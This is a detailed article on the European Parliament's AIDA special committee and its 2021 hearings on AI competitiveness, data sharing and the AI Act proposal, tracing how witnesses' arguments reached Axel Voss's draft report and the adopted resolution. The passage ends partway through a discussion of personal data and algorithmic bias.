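# The European Parliament AIDA committee's 2021 hearings on AI competitiveness, data and the AI Act proposal

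## The AIDA committee, its 2021 sessions and the papers they produced

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament that worked from September 2020 to March 2022. Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union (EU), shares the power to pass EU laws with the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Both normally act on proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 21 April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act, a draft regulation with common rules for AI systems across the EU. AIDA questioned the Commission about the proposal and heard outside experts on whether European companies could compete in AI and who should have access to data. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wrote the committee's final report, which Parliament adopted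 as a resolution in May 2022.

### Mandate and powers

The European Parliament passed its *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. AIDA's remit went beyond competitiveness, data and regulation. The committee was to analyse AI's effect on the EU economy, in fields including skills, employment, health, transport, defence and e-government, and to investigate the difficulties of deploying AI. According to the decision, as quoted in *AI Committee of European Parliament Begins Work* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, members wanted a "holistic approach providing a common, long-term position" and a report on common EU objectives.

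Parliament decided to set up AIDA on 18 June 2020. The decision, published in the Polish edition of the Official Journal as *Powołanie komisji specjalnej ds. cyfryzacji i sztucznej inteligencji* (European Parliament, 2020), is based on Rule 207 of Parliament's rules, which governs special committees. A special committee studies a subject for a fixed time and then dissolves. Bills go to the standing committees, so AIDA could recommend what the AI Act should contain but could not amend it. Many AIDA members also sat on standing committees, however. Andrus Ansip, for example, was a vice-chair of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) while he was a member of AIDA. Such members could use arguments they had heard in AIDA when working on legislation, even if no AIDA paper recorded those arguments.

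AIDA had 33 members. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* reports that at their first meeting they elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, as chair by acclamation. Tudorache said the committee would "look beyond regulation" and work on a medium- and long-term plan for AI in Europe. Voss became rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and negotiates its text with the other political groups. EU Monitor's *Special committee on artificial intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA)* gives the committee's term as twelve months, which Parliament could extend. Parliament extended the term, which would otherwise have ended in September 2021, before Voss had tabled his draft.

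### Hearings, working papers and reports

At a public hearing, outside experts speak by invitation and then answer members' questions. An exchange of views is a session with an official or a commissioner, without a panel of outside experts. Neither ends in a vote, and nothing a speaker proposes there binds the committee. (Parliament's minutes also use "exchange of views" for the question round inside a hearing, which can confuse anyone who tries to count sessions by type.)

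After a hearing, AIDA published a working paper, a synthesis of a few pages. It had no legal force and members did not vote on it, so its ideas were not positions of the committee. Members do vote on the own-initiative report. The rapporteur writes a draft, members table amendments, the committee votes, and then the whole Parliament votes in plenary. The result is a resolution, a formal statement of Parliament's opinion that the Commission may take up or ignore.

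The phrase "Voss's working documents" therefore needs some care. In the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), Voss lists his sources over more than five pages, including six AIDA working papers on health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. He cites these as the committee's papers, which synthesised what other people had said, and lists no working document under his own name.

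### The sessions of 2021

Seven sessions bear on competitiveness, data or the AI Act proposal. The speakers' names for three of them come from European Parliament minutes: *Procès verbal Réunion du 14 janvier 2021* (2021), *Minuti tal-laqgħa tal-Erbgħa, it-2 ta' Ġunju 2021* (2021) and *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 septembre 2021* (2021). The names for two more come from the Parliament's programmes, *AI Industry showcase* (2021) and *Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Decade* (2021), which are slightly weaker evidence because they show who was due to speak.

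| Date (2021) | Session | Speakers and posts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Session with experts from the European University Institute, Florence | Dr Francesca Lagioia (legal informatics and technology law); Prof. Nicolas Petit (models of AI regulation); Prof. Giacomo Calzolari (AI and consumer prices); Prof. Giovanni Sartor (filtering of online content) |
| 23 March | Public hearing on AI and competitiveness | Prof. Volker Markl, co-director of the Berlin research institute BIFOLD (invited, second panel); no other names in the committee's working paper or press release |
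| 2 June | Exchange of views on the AI Act proposal, jointly with IMCO | Margrethe Vestager, Executive Vice-President of the Commission for a Europe Fit for the Digital Age |
| 18 June | Workshop, "AI Industry showcase" | Michael Fausten, head of research, Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence; Anne Duboscq, public affairs director, Bastien Verdebout, product manager, and Guillaume Salou, IT director, OVHcloud; Jesica Rivero Espinosa, project manager, Fundación ONCE / Inserta; Alessandro Palmas, head of R&D at Nurjana Technologies, jointly with Davide Rastelli, who managed technical work and R&D at NPC Spacemind; Charles Cohen, president and founder, BodyGuard |
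| 6 September | Exchange of views on digital policy, five committees | Margrethe Vestager |
| 30 September | Exchange of views with the Commission, then public hearing on AI and the data strategy | Commission: Kilian Gross, head of the unit for AI policy development and coordination, DG CNECT (the digital department). Panel 1: Jeremy Rollison, senior director for data policy, Microsoft; Gemma Galdón, founder of the Eticas Foundation and Eticas Consulting; Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder and head of research and development, The GovLab, New York University; Walter Palmetshofer, policy and research, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany. Panel 2: Prof. Luís Paulo Reis, University of Porto; Prof. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, University of Bonn; Prof. Thomas Bolander, Technical University of Denmark; Sarah Chander, senior policy adviser, European Digital Rights (EDRi) |
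| 8 November | Meeting with national parliaments | Dita Charanzová, Vice-President of Parliament; Margrethe Vestager; Christa Schweng, President of the European Economic and Social Committee; Andrej Černigoj (Slovenia); Christine Hennion and André Gattolin (France); Jiří Dušek (Czech Republic); Lucilla Sioli, director, DG CNECT |

The January session came three months before the AI Act proposal. Hanspach and Sanchez del Villar Santamaría (2021), who wrote a policy brief based on the session, describe presentations on the difficulty of writing law for new technologies, on algorithmic collusion (pricing software that ends up keeping prices high) and on content filtering. Forty minutes of the agenda went to the four experts and fifty-five to questions. One member from each of the seven political groups spoke, and Voss spoke at the opening and the close.

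The competitiveness hearing also took place four weeks before the proposal, so its experts' comments on regulation concerned a law they expected but had not read. The working paper on the hearing appeared in May, after the proposal, and still refers to "upcoming EU legislation on AI".

Only one of the seven sessions, on 2 June, was devoted solely to the AI Act proposal. It lasted an hour and forty-two minutes. Vestager presented the text, and members of the two committees then spoke 23 times in two rounds of questions.

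The workshop of 18 June differed from the other sessions. Each organisation had fifteen minutes to present its work and ten for questions, and the descriptions in the programme are plainly the organisations' own publicity (BodyGuard's gives a detection rate of 90% for hateful content). Members learned what firms were building, but the workshop offered little evidence about what the law should be.

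Accounts differ on which committees took part on 6 September. Agence Europe's *Targeted online advertising, Margrethe Vestager seeks balance* reports that Vestager appeared before four committees, namely IMCO, AIDA and the committees on industry and on civil liberties. But the session notice from IEU Monitoring, a service that tracks EU policy, lists those four as associated committees and the special committee on foreign interference in democratic processes (INGE) as host, so five took part. The subjects the two sources mention are data policy and the bills on digital services and digital markets. Neither source mentions the AI Act proposal.

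Tudorache invited members of national parliaments to the meeting of 8 November, and the programme set aside ninety minutes for discussion with them. Turnout could be low; the minutes of the Luxembourg parliament's committee on digital affairs and media, the *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 08 novembre 2021* (2021), list two members as present and thirteen as excused. Voss, who had already written his draft by then, was due to give closing remarks.

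### From draft to resolution

The draft report, number PE680.928, is dated 2 November 2021. The copy on Voss's website is dated 9 November, the day he presented it to the committee. The report is 55 pages long, and its second chapter consists of six case studies which, he wrote, "reflect the main topics of the public hearings". The case studies match the six working papers on his list one for one.

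Data has no case study of its own, and the working paper on the data hearing is not in the draft's list of sources because it was published only in November. The minutes of 30 September list Voss among those attending the hearing, but not among those who spoke. The January session has a clearer link to the draft through one of its witnesses, Petit. Voss cites a European University Institute working paper, *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, and the January minutes give the same title for Petit's recent publication. The citation does not show which paragraph of the draft, if any, draws on the paper.

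Table.Media's *AIDA report on AI* (2021) predicted on the day of the presentation that some of the recommendations would be disputed. The draft's heavy emphasis on a global technology race was an obvious possible cause. Members had until noon on 16 December to table amendments, which filled five documents. The committee continued to hear experts in the meantime, and the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 novembre 2021* (2021) records a hearing on AI and bias that could affect the amendments but came too late for the draft.

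Negotiations were slow. By 10 February 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report*, the groups had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second, such as AI in medicine. They had still not agreed on the Green Deal, job security and parts of the chapter on democracy, and the vote was less than six weeks away.

The committee voted on 22 March, one day before its mandate ended. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) shows that members first adopted all the compromise amendments, which the groups negotiate to replace their competing amendments. The final vote was 25 to 2, with 6 abstentions. All 33 seats were represented, and no group split its vote. The EPP, the centre-left S&D, Renew, the Greens and two unaffiliated members voted in favour, The Left voted against, and the conservative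 ECR and far-right ID abstained. In closing, Tudorache presented the text as the outcome of all the committee's work, including its hearings and working papers. That claim is fair, but it is too general to link any particular witness to any particular paragraph.

Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. By then the text was no longer Voss's alone, so any comparison has to distinguish his draft from the resolution. For example, the draft put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at more than 11 billion euros and, in the same sentence, called that sum almost equal to China's GDP. The resolution changed the figure to 11 trillion.

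### What the record contains

The minutes are good evidence of who spoke, but they record almost nothing of what was said. Those of 2 June summarise Vestager's presentation in a single sentence. The attendance records also have gaps. The list for that day omits Iban García Del Blanco and Liesje Schreinemacher, although the same minutes record both as speaking, so Voss's omission from it does not prove that he was absent.

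Only the working papers set out the arguments, and the two most relevant here are very different. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on AI and the Data Strategy* (2021) summarises each speaker in turn, by name and post, so a reader can tell who held which view. However, it paraphrases the speakers, leaves out members' questions and the answers to them, and covers some speakers in more detail than others (eight sentences for Verhulst, two for Chander).

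The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and Competitiveness’* (2021) names no speakers, and its introduction describes it as a synthesis of "some of the arguments" from the hearing. A suggestion that lawmakers make codes of conduct mandatory appears one paragraph away from advice to avoid over-regulation, and readers cannot tell whether two experts disagreed or one held both views. The press release on the hearing, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, places the warning that people may lose control when they delegate decisions to AI in the second panel, on business. The working paper places the same point under governance, the subject of the first panel. The press release quotes only Tudorache.

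Markl's name is known because his institute, BIFOLD, announced his invitation in *European data sovereignty is a critical success factor* (2021). If the minutes of 23 March are like the others, they would name the other panellists but not show who made which argument.

Verbatim reports would settle much of this, and AIDA published some. *Global challenges of AI, a perspective from AIDA*, by Marcus Scheuren of the committee's secretariat, lists the address of a "Verbatim Reports" page. IEU Monitoring (2021) has an entry dated 16 April 2021 for verbatim reports of AIDA meetings and hearings. Neither source identifies the sessions covered. Going by the date, the reports listed that April could cover at most two of the seven sessions in the table, those of 14 January and 23 March. Parliament also put video of some sessions online. The press release on the competitiveness hearing links to a recording,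 and the programme for 8 November announced a webstream.

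## Competitiveness: investment, scale and digital sovereignty

Several speakers at AIDA's hearing of 23 March 2021 said that Europe was falling behind in AI, but they meant different things. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the EPP, looked at the amount of money invested. Tudorache wanted firms to grow, and in the European Parliament's press release he called for start-ups to "become unicorns, go global, become tech giants" (a unicorn is a start-up valued at over a billion dollars). Volker Markl, a computer scientist from BIFOLD, spoke about skills and control of the infrastructure on which AI runs. Such control is usually called digital sovereignty, which means Europe's ability to run its digital economy on infrastructure and rules that it controls.

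According to Voss's draft for the European Parliament, only four of the world's 100 leading AI companies were from the EU, and US firms made 130 acquisitions of AI companies in 2020, while EU firms made 30. His proposed remedies were mostly financial. In a longer version, which he posted on his website because the official draft had a length limit, he proposed an AI investment fund run by leading investors and a European stock exchange like NASDAQ, so that growing companies could raise money without moving to the United States.

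According to the draft, the EU had 7.8 million information-technology specialists in 2019, and the number had been growing by 4.2% a year. The Commission projected a need for 20 million, which would take about 23 years to reach at that rate. The European Parliament's working paper on the hearing adds that companies must retrain most of their employees, not only those in IT, and that small firms often give away industrial data because they do not know what it is worth. A large research laboratory would help only slightly with either problem.

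### The case for a "CERN for AI"

Warborn nevertheless called for "a CERN for AI", a laboratory named after the European particle-physics centre in Geneva, to be located in Europe's most competitive AI region. The fullest account of the debate is Science|Business' *Call for a ‘CERN for AI’ as Parliament hears warnings* (2021), which names the people behind arguments that the committee's own papers leave anonymous. Besides Markl, it quotes Marina Geymonat of Telecom Italia, Sebastian Wieczorek of the software company SAP, Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum, Kristi Talving of the Estonian economics ministry, Moojan Asghari of the network Women in AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

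Warborn started from the premise that Europe invests far less in AI than its rivals, putting annual investment at €25 billion in the US, €10 billion in China and roughly €2 billion in Europe. The article gives no source for these figures and does not specify whether they cover public money, private money or both, which matters a good deal. The table sets them beside the figures in Voss's draft and in the European Parliament's *Relazione AIDA Intelligenza Artificiale*, the report the committee adopted in March 2022. Voss took the private and public investment figures from a Deutsche Bank paper of March 2020, a year before the hearing.

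| Investment in AI, € billion a year | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warborn, at the hearing | 25 | 10 | about 2 |
| Private investment, 2018 (draft) | 31 | 21 | 3.4 |
| Venture capital and private equity (draft) | 12.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Venture capital and private equity, 2019 (committee report) | 12.6 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Public investment (draft and committee report) | 5.1 | up to 6.8 | 1 |

Europe comes last in every row, so the premise holds, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The US invests 12.5 times as much as Europe by Warborn's figures, about nine times as much by Deutsche Bank's figures for private investment, and 4.5 times as much by the committee's figures for venture capital and private equity.

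Warborn's US figure matches the committee report's figure for annual equity investment in AI and blockchain *worldwide*, €25 billion. The US and China together account for more than 80% of that total, and the EU for 7%, or about €1.75 billion. If Warborn's "roughly €2 billion" for Europe came from the same series, he (or the reporter) may have mistaken the world total for the American one. That is a guess, and other measures put US investment above €25 billion. Estimates for Europe vary too. The committee report also cites one of €7.9 to €9 billion for 2019, so anyone quoting Warborn's €2 billion should say what it covers.

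Another argument was that Europe wastes the little it spends by scattering it. Warborn wanted the EU to concentrate its money instead of dividing it among separate initiatives. Markl said that "de-centralisation doesn't allow us to reach economies of scale" and that digital sovereignty is hard to reach without scale. His example was GAIA-X, a European cloud-computing initiative with many participants.

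The case for a single large AI centre is most convincing for computing power, where one large installation can do work that many small ones cannot. It is weaker for research talent, some of which a new centre would have to take from existing universities. Voss complained in his draft that the EU had no AI ecosystem comparable to Silicon Valley, Boston, Toronto, Tel Aviv or Seoul. But many firms and universities compete in those regions, so they are better evidence for putting people close together than for putting everyone in one institution.

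From these premises Warborn concluded that Europe needed one central facility. Geymonat agreed with him and told members to "put all our money on one horse", but she meant a supranational body that would join European companies together. Markl proposed a shared platform for storing data, hosting algorithms and processing. A research laboratory, an industrial consortium and a computing utility have different users and budgets, so a member persuaded by all three speakers would still not have known what to build. Putting all the money into one project also risks losing it if that project fails.

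The argument also fails to account for most of the missing money being private. According to the Deutsche Bank figures, the EU trailed the US by almost €28 billion a year in private investment and about €4 billion in public investment. A public laboratory would directly address the public shortfall, but it would address the private one only if it attracted investors or produced companies. Nobody quoted from the hearing explained how it would do either.

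Khalil Rouhana, deputy director-general of the Commission's digital department, spoke for the Commission. He expected up to €135 billion from the EU's COVID-19 recovery plan to go into digital infrastructure and schemes, and hoped that much of it would fund AI. He also promised "targeted investment into lighthouses of AI research" and argued that Europe's brand was services people could trust. His answer addressed the amount of money more than its concentration. Member states spend the recovery money through national plans, which is the kind of dispersal Warborn was complaining about. The plural "lighthouses" also suggested several research centres.

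### Markl's platform and the committee's texts

Markl's contribution is the best case for tracing a witness's words, because BIFOLD published his three-point statement before the hearing. Much of it reappears, unattributed, in the working paper of May 2021. Markl called for an "independent, technical infrastructure and ecosystem" for creating, sharing and using data and algorithms, and the working paper uses the same phrase. Both texts recommend going beyond "data exchange and multi-cloud considerations" such as GAIA-X and applying "software-hardware co-design principles". The working paper also repeats his numbered list of goals, turning the sentence that introduced the list into a fifth item. These similarities are too extensive to be a coincidence, so Markl's statement almost certainly influenced the working paper.

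The differences are more interesting than the overlap:

| Markl's statement, March 2021 | Working paper, May 2021 |
|---|---|
| "massive investments in research" | "further investments in research" |
| "easy-to-use, integrated single platform" | "easy-to-use, integrated platforms" |
| avoid the "complexity and cacophony of too many stakeholders" | avoid the "complexity and management constraints of too many stakeholders" |
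| "a single institution with a clear vision, mission and objectives" | "a single vision, mission and set of objectives" |

The working paper also turns Markl's "must" and "should" into "could", as it does with most recommendations. That is house style, but replacing a single institution with a single vision changes the substance, since many organisations can share a vision and GAIA-X's participants would presumably say that they do. Markl could have softened the point himself when he spoke, but Science|Business reports that he attacked decentralisation at the hearing, so the change more likely came afterwards. Markl wanted to move beyond North American and Chinese solutions so that Europe could compete and shape the digital world through its own industry. The working paper adds a new justification, that such solutions may not suit European norms on privacy and ethics.

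Less of this reached Voss's draft. One footnote cites the working paper, at a paragraph stating that the EU lacks high-performance digital infrastructure and a genuine AI ecosystem with "excellence clusters". This is a documented link between Markl's diagnosis and the draft, though other speakers may have shared that diagnosis, and there is no such link for his remedy. Voss called elsewhere for "a single AI mission with clear milestones", which resembles the working paper's single mission, but he was writing about research networks, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he drew on the paper.

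Unlike Markl, Voss urged a move from centralised cloud models towards processing data closer to where people and machines produce it. In the longer version he asked the Commission to scale up GAIA-X, which Markl had cited as a bad example, and suggested that it could become the blueprint for common European data spaces. The two positions are partly compatible, because a single organisation could in principle run computers in many places, but Voss was not asking for Markl's platform. He also wanted the EU to depend less on foreign hardware, software and services, yet the longer version warns against endorsing "types of AI sovereignty" because, it says, they regularly lead to economic setbacks.

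Voss's draft is closer to a different passage of the working paper. That passage advises the EU to forge alliances with like-minded partners and overcome regulatory divergences over "privacy rights, data flows and taxation". The draft has the EU forging an alliance with like-minded partners to overcome regulatory divergence over "privacy rights, data flows or competition rules". There is no footnote, but Voss listed the working paper among his sources, and the order of ideas and most of the words are the same, so borrowing is the most likely explanation. It is unknown which speaker first made the point.

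The committee's report of March 2022 repeats the complaint about infrastructure in milder terms and drops the footnote to the working paper. It also adds a clause on the "peculiar cluster-network structure" of European innovation, as opposed to centralised and state-supported systems. The adopted text describes decentralisation, which Markl had called the obstacle, as simply a feature of how Europe works.

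### The dispute over the draft

The larger dispute was over Voss's account of competition. Presenting the draft on 9 November 2021, he warned that without action EU values would be "marginalised" and European companies "sidelined", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*. The draft was blunter, describing the global technology race as "a fight for survival" in which the EU could become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". It concluded that the EU was "currently on the losing side". The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2022) reports that progressive groups criticised this narrative for focusing too much on international competition and presenting the EU as inevitably falling behind.

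Members tabled more than 1,100 amendments. The European Parliament's *Amendements 556* (2021) begins at paragraph 63 of the draft, and the European Parliament's *Amendements 826* (2021), which runs to number 1,108, begins at paragraph 104. Because amendments are numbered in the order of the text, roughly half of those 1,108 concerned the preamble and the first 63 of 165 paragraphs, where Voss had set out the technology race and most of the case studies. Some of the later ones were probably his own, because he had announced that he would table the policy recommendations missing from the official draft as amendments.

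The committee's report softened the draft's language, though comparing the two texts cannot show which members were behind which changes. The "global tech race" became a "global competition". The committee dropped the references to a fight for survival and a digital colony, and warned instead that the EU would have to follow "rules and standards set by others". Voss had written that the EU trailed the US and China in "virtually every category". The adopted text says "many categories" and acknowledges Europe's strong position in industrial software and robotics. The committee also lowered the ambition in one place. Voss regretted that the EU was far from becoming a global leader in AI, while the committee regretted that it was far from "becoming competitive".

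The committee changed Voss's explanation of Europe's weakness as well as his tone. Voss had blamed Europe's own failure to commercialise its inventions, which allowed foreign corporations to take its best ideas, talent and companies. In the corresponding passage of its report, the committee instead blamed market concentration, which allows a few mostly American platforms to attract all three. Voss's explanation would favour more capital and lighter burdens for European firms, while the committee's would favour competition law. The committee kept recommendations of both kinds.

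Despite its critics, the report still concludes that Europe lags, and it still ends with a roadmap for "becoming a global leader". Voss did not change his view either. A week before the committee voted, he published his *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'* (2022), subtitled "How to become a global leader". Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that he again warned of "digital colonies" in the plenary debate in May.

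The committee's redrafting also removed a productivity estimate from the paragraph that opens the case study on the labour market. The estimate was in Voss's draft, but by March 2022 the corresponding paragraph had only the statement that AI "could increase capital and labour productivity". On the morning of the committee vote, Voss's political group still publicised the estimate in a press release, the EPP Group's *Artificial Intelligence can increase European productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035* (2022), which attributed it to "Voss' Report".

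Voss's footnote leads to *Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence*, a study that Parliament's own policy department published in June 2020, before the committee first met. No AIDA witness was the source of the range. The draft gives the range for *labour* productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour, and makes the gains conditional on infrastructure and training. The press release kept the condition but dropped the word "labour". The range is of little use for policy because neither text explains why the top is more than three times the bottom, or what the increase is measured against.

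### From one centre to a network

The idea of a central facility came closest to success in Voss's draft. He backed an "AI lighthouse" under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, as the continent's pioneering centre of excellence, and asked for about €1 billion a year for ten years. He also criticised the EU's existing innovation hubs for being "dotted across the continent", although his remedy was a better-coordinated cluster of decentralised hubs. The resolution of May 2022 replaced the single lighthouse with several, which were to form networks of research organisations. Voss now described them to Science|Business as a way to "pool and combine European resources", and told the same outlet that the main barrier was market fragmentation. The Commission also funded a network. CORDIS, its research database, lists the call for proposals as *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*,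 with the subtitle "Expanding the European AI lighthouse".

Members of the European Parliament complained about scale again in *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution on AI and trade adopted on 20 May 2026. They said competitiveness depended on "access to data, computing capacity, energy, connectivity, capital and skills". Energy was the notable addition to what speakers had discussed in March 2021. Members noted that just 6% of worldwide investment in AI start-ups between January and June 2024 went to the EU. They also warned that the EU's semiconductor law and its "AI factories", computing centres for AI developers, might fall short because of "fragmented delivery and limited scale". Markl had said much the same about GAIA-X, though the resolution does not connect the warning to him. On sovereignty, members asked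 the Commission to favour EU-based cloud providers when public bodies buy critical services, while keeping the market open to like-minded foreign suppliers that meet EU requirements.

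## Data: who holds it, who may use it and under what rules

On 30 September 2021, AIDA held a hearing on data. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, the Finnish Social Democrat who chaired it, compared AI algorithms to an engine and data to its fuel. *One particular aspect of the digital transformation* (Mackay, 2021) reports that she also warned against simply "opening the data floodgates" and wanted fair rules that people could trust. Five of the eight experts mainly wanted Europe to share more data, though they disagreed about who should control it. The other three doubted that a shortage of data was the main problem.

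Before the experts spoke, Kilian Gross, the Commission official responsible for AI policy, named data, computing infrastructure and skills as the conditions for Europe to become an AI hub, according to the European Parliament's working paper on the hearing. The Commission had proposed one law on data, the Data Governance Act, in November 2020 and was still preparing another, the Data Act. Gross also described the Digital Compass, a set of targets for 2030 that included more skilled workers, wider 5G coverage, a first computer with quantum acceleration and fully online public services. Each member state would draw up its own roadmap, and an annual review would track progress. None of the targets he listed covered data sharing by companies or governments.

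The experts had little chance of changing the first of the two laws because Parliament's industry committee had already adopted its position by 66 votes to none, with 6 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European data governance takes another step forward in European Parliament* reported in July. The Data Act was still open, but members were more interested in relations with the United States, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence and data strategy, MEPs discuss international cooperation*. Warborn wanted the EU to stay as aligned with the US as possible, while the Spanish Socialist Ibán García Del Blanco thought the EU should not wait for anyone.

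### Four ways to share data

The experts proposed four remedies, which differ mainly in who controls the data. The working paper is vague about that control in places, so parts of the table are based on how such arrangements usually work.

| Remedy | Who holds the data | Who decides on its use | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data (Rollison, Palmetshofer) | The body that collected it, which publishes copies | Anyone, within the terms of the licence | A few countries or companies hold most data; real-time data is scarce |
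| Data collaboratives (Verhulst) | The companies, research institutions and agencies taking part | The participants, with advice from data stewards and citizens | No single participant has enough data to solve a public problem |
| Data trustees (Specht-Riemenschneider) | A neutral body, or the original holder with that body controlling access | The trustee, under legal rules or individuals' permissions | Researchers cannot reach data held by big technology companies |
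| Freer flow of public-sector data (Reis) | Public administrations | The administrations, within the law | Governments lack usable data for AI in their own services |

Jeremy Rollison of Microsoft argued for open data because he feared a "data divide" that would also make AI systems more biased. He added that data can lose its value if the people analysing it lack the right expertise and tools. This is a problem for his proposal, because opening data doesn't give everyone the same ability to use it. If a transport authority publishes its passenger data, a two-person start-up and Microsoft get the same file, but Microsoft has far more staff and computing power to exploit it. Microsoft also sells the expertise and tools that others need to use such data.

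Walter Palmetshofer of the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany was more concerned about delay, especially in health and transport. He relied on the Open Data Directive, a 2019 EU law on the reuse of public-sector information. The directive suits that complaint, because it tells public bodies to release fast-changing data as soon as they collect it. It does much less for his other complaint, that civil society should not be "begging companies to share their data", since it gives nobody a general right to private companies' data. (The working paper has him asking for the directive's transposition into "international law". He almost certainly said national law, which is where member states implement directives.)

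Stefaan Verhulst's data collaboratives share data only among their participants. For example, a phone company could give a city unpublished figures on how crowds move to help it plan bus routes. Verhulst was worried about unequal access to data, computing power and expertise, and a collaborative can pool all three. But a company can refuse to join. He hoped that more determined reuse of data would create public demand for collaboratives, and that citizens' assemblies would help decide which uses were acceptable. He also wanted research into which models work, so the evidence for his proposal was presumably still limited.

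Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a specialist in data law, wanted a neutral trustee to give scientists access to data. The working paper describes trustees as personal information management systems, a term normally used for tools that let people control permissions for their own data. This leaves it unclear whether the individual or the trustee makes the final decision. It is also unclear why a technology company would hand over a valuable dataset. Specht-Riemenschneider called for laws that create incentives to develop trustees, and Mackay reports that she also spoke of access rights and sector-specific rules, for example on health data. An access right would probably achieve more than an incentive because it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

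Luís Paulo Reis, of the University of Porto, asked for a freer flow of non-personal public-sector data and anonymised personal data. His was the easiest case to make, because governments already hold the data he wanted to release. Public bodies could then use "configurable AI", regulated at EU level but adapted to a region, a country or even a single citizen. The weak point is anonymisation, because a record without a name can still identify someone through a combination of age, postcode and illness.

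### Whether more data makes better AI

Thomas Bolander, a Danish professor of AI, disputed the idea that AI mainly needs more data. He argued that collecting more would not make systems fairer, and that developers should work on algorithms with social intelligence, roughly the ability to take other people's perspectives into account. His argument is most convincing where a decision has to be acceptable to the person it affects. For example, a system could process millions of past decisions on welfare benefits without representing why a claimant would find one of them unfair. But later progress does not support separating data from algorithms as sharply as he did. The large language models of the following years came from better algorithms combined with far more text and computing power.

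Gemma Galdón, the founder of Eticas, was concerned that public bodies were using AI to decide who could receive health care or social services. She said these systems were similar to ones US technology companies had built to increase advertising revenue. More data of the same kind does not solve this problem, because software trained on advertising clicks learns to predict clicks, which does not help a welfare office. Galdón's claim that new software reaches consumers without oversight was too broad, since the GDPR and consumer law already applied, but her point about reuse doesn't depend on it. She wanted the EU to promote a market for better technology as well as regulate, which went further than the duties on high-risk systems in the AI Act proposal.

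Sarah Chander, of the digital-rights network EDRi, said that promoting the uptake of AI should not be an end in itself, and that a general call for more AI and more data could strengthen the big technology companies. Her first objection applies to a target that the committee kept from the European Parliament's draft report, in which Voss asked the Commission to pursue its ambition that 75% of European companies adopt cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. A company would count towards that figure whether or not it benefited from the technology.

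### The GDPR and purpose limitation

At the competitiveness hearing in March, speakers had already blamed the GDPR for holding back AI. Science|Business' *Call for a ‘CERN for AI’ as Parliament hears warnings on risk* (2021) quotes Sebastian Wieczorek of SAP as saying that the GDPR's rules run counter to the "creative experimentation" AI needs. He complained that companies have to define a purpose for using data and delete the data once they have achieved it.

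Wieczorek was describing the GDPR's rules on purpose limitation and storage limitation. Under the first, an organisation that collects personal data must specify its purpose and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Under the second, it may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. A company that wants to train an AI model on old customer records must therefore assess whether training is compatible with the reason it collected them, considering how closely the two purposes are linked, what customers would expect, how sensitive the records are, how the new use could affect the people concerned and what safeguards it can add. If the new use is incompatible, the company generally needs consent or a specific legal basis. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible uses, provided there are safeguards, and it does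 not cover truly anonymous data.

The rule is a burden on AI developers, who often discover what a dataset is good for only by experimenting with it. But Wieczorek overstated the problem when he said that all data potentially contains personal information. A furnace's temperature is not personal information, but a log that also names the furnace operator contains some, and somebody has to separate the two. Voss's draft states that most of the *non-personal* data generated in the EU goes unused. The GDPR does not apply to that data, so it can explain why the data goes unused only where companies are unsure which of their data is personal.

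Markl agreed with Wieczorek and called the process "slow and complex" for researchers and companies. As an example, he said he thought privacy had kept Germany's COVID-19 tracing app from being effective. This is a poor example for AI because tracing infections is different from training a model. He also left out how many people would have refused to install a more intrusive app.

The same reasoning supports purpose limitation. Patients tell a doctor things they would hide from an employer or an insurer, partly because the doctor may not pass the information on for any purpose she likes. Looser rules could leave Europe with less data, or less accurate data. They would also give the most help to the companies that already hold the most data, which is the outcome Chander feared. The European Parliament's working paper on the March hearing credits the GDPR with increasing trust, but it also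 suggests that the law on personal data "may have to be adapted" because privacy risks mainly depend on how people use data. That is an odd argument against purpose limitation, which restricts how people use data.

### Personal data and bias

Another of Voss's arguments for looser rules, according to Science|Business, was that AI systems need easier access to personal data to cancel out algorithmic bias. Moojan Asghari of Women in AI told the same hearing that "if bias goes in, bias comes out". Each of them is right about a different kind of bias.

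Suppose a hospital wants software that flags patients who may have heart disease. It has records of 950 men and 50 women with the same symptoms, all of whom have had a reliable test. In both groups, 60% turned out to be ill, but the margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points for the men and 14 for the women, so the software could easily misjudge women. If other hospitals supply records of 900 more women, the women's margin also falls to about 3 points. The extra personal data reduces the bias, but purpose limitation may prevent the other hospitals from sharing it because they collected it for treatment.

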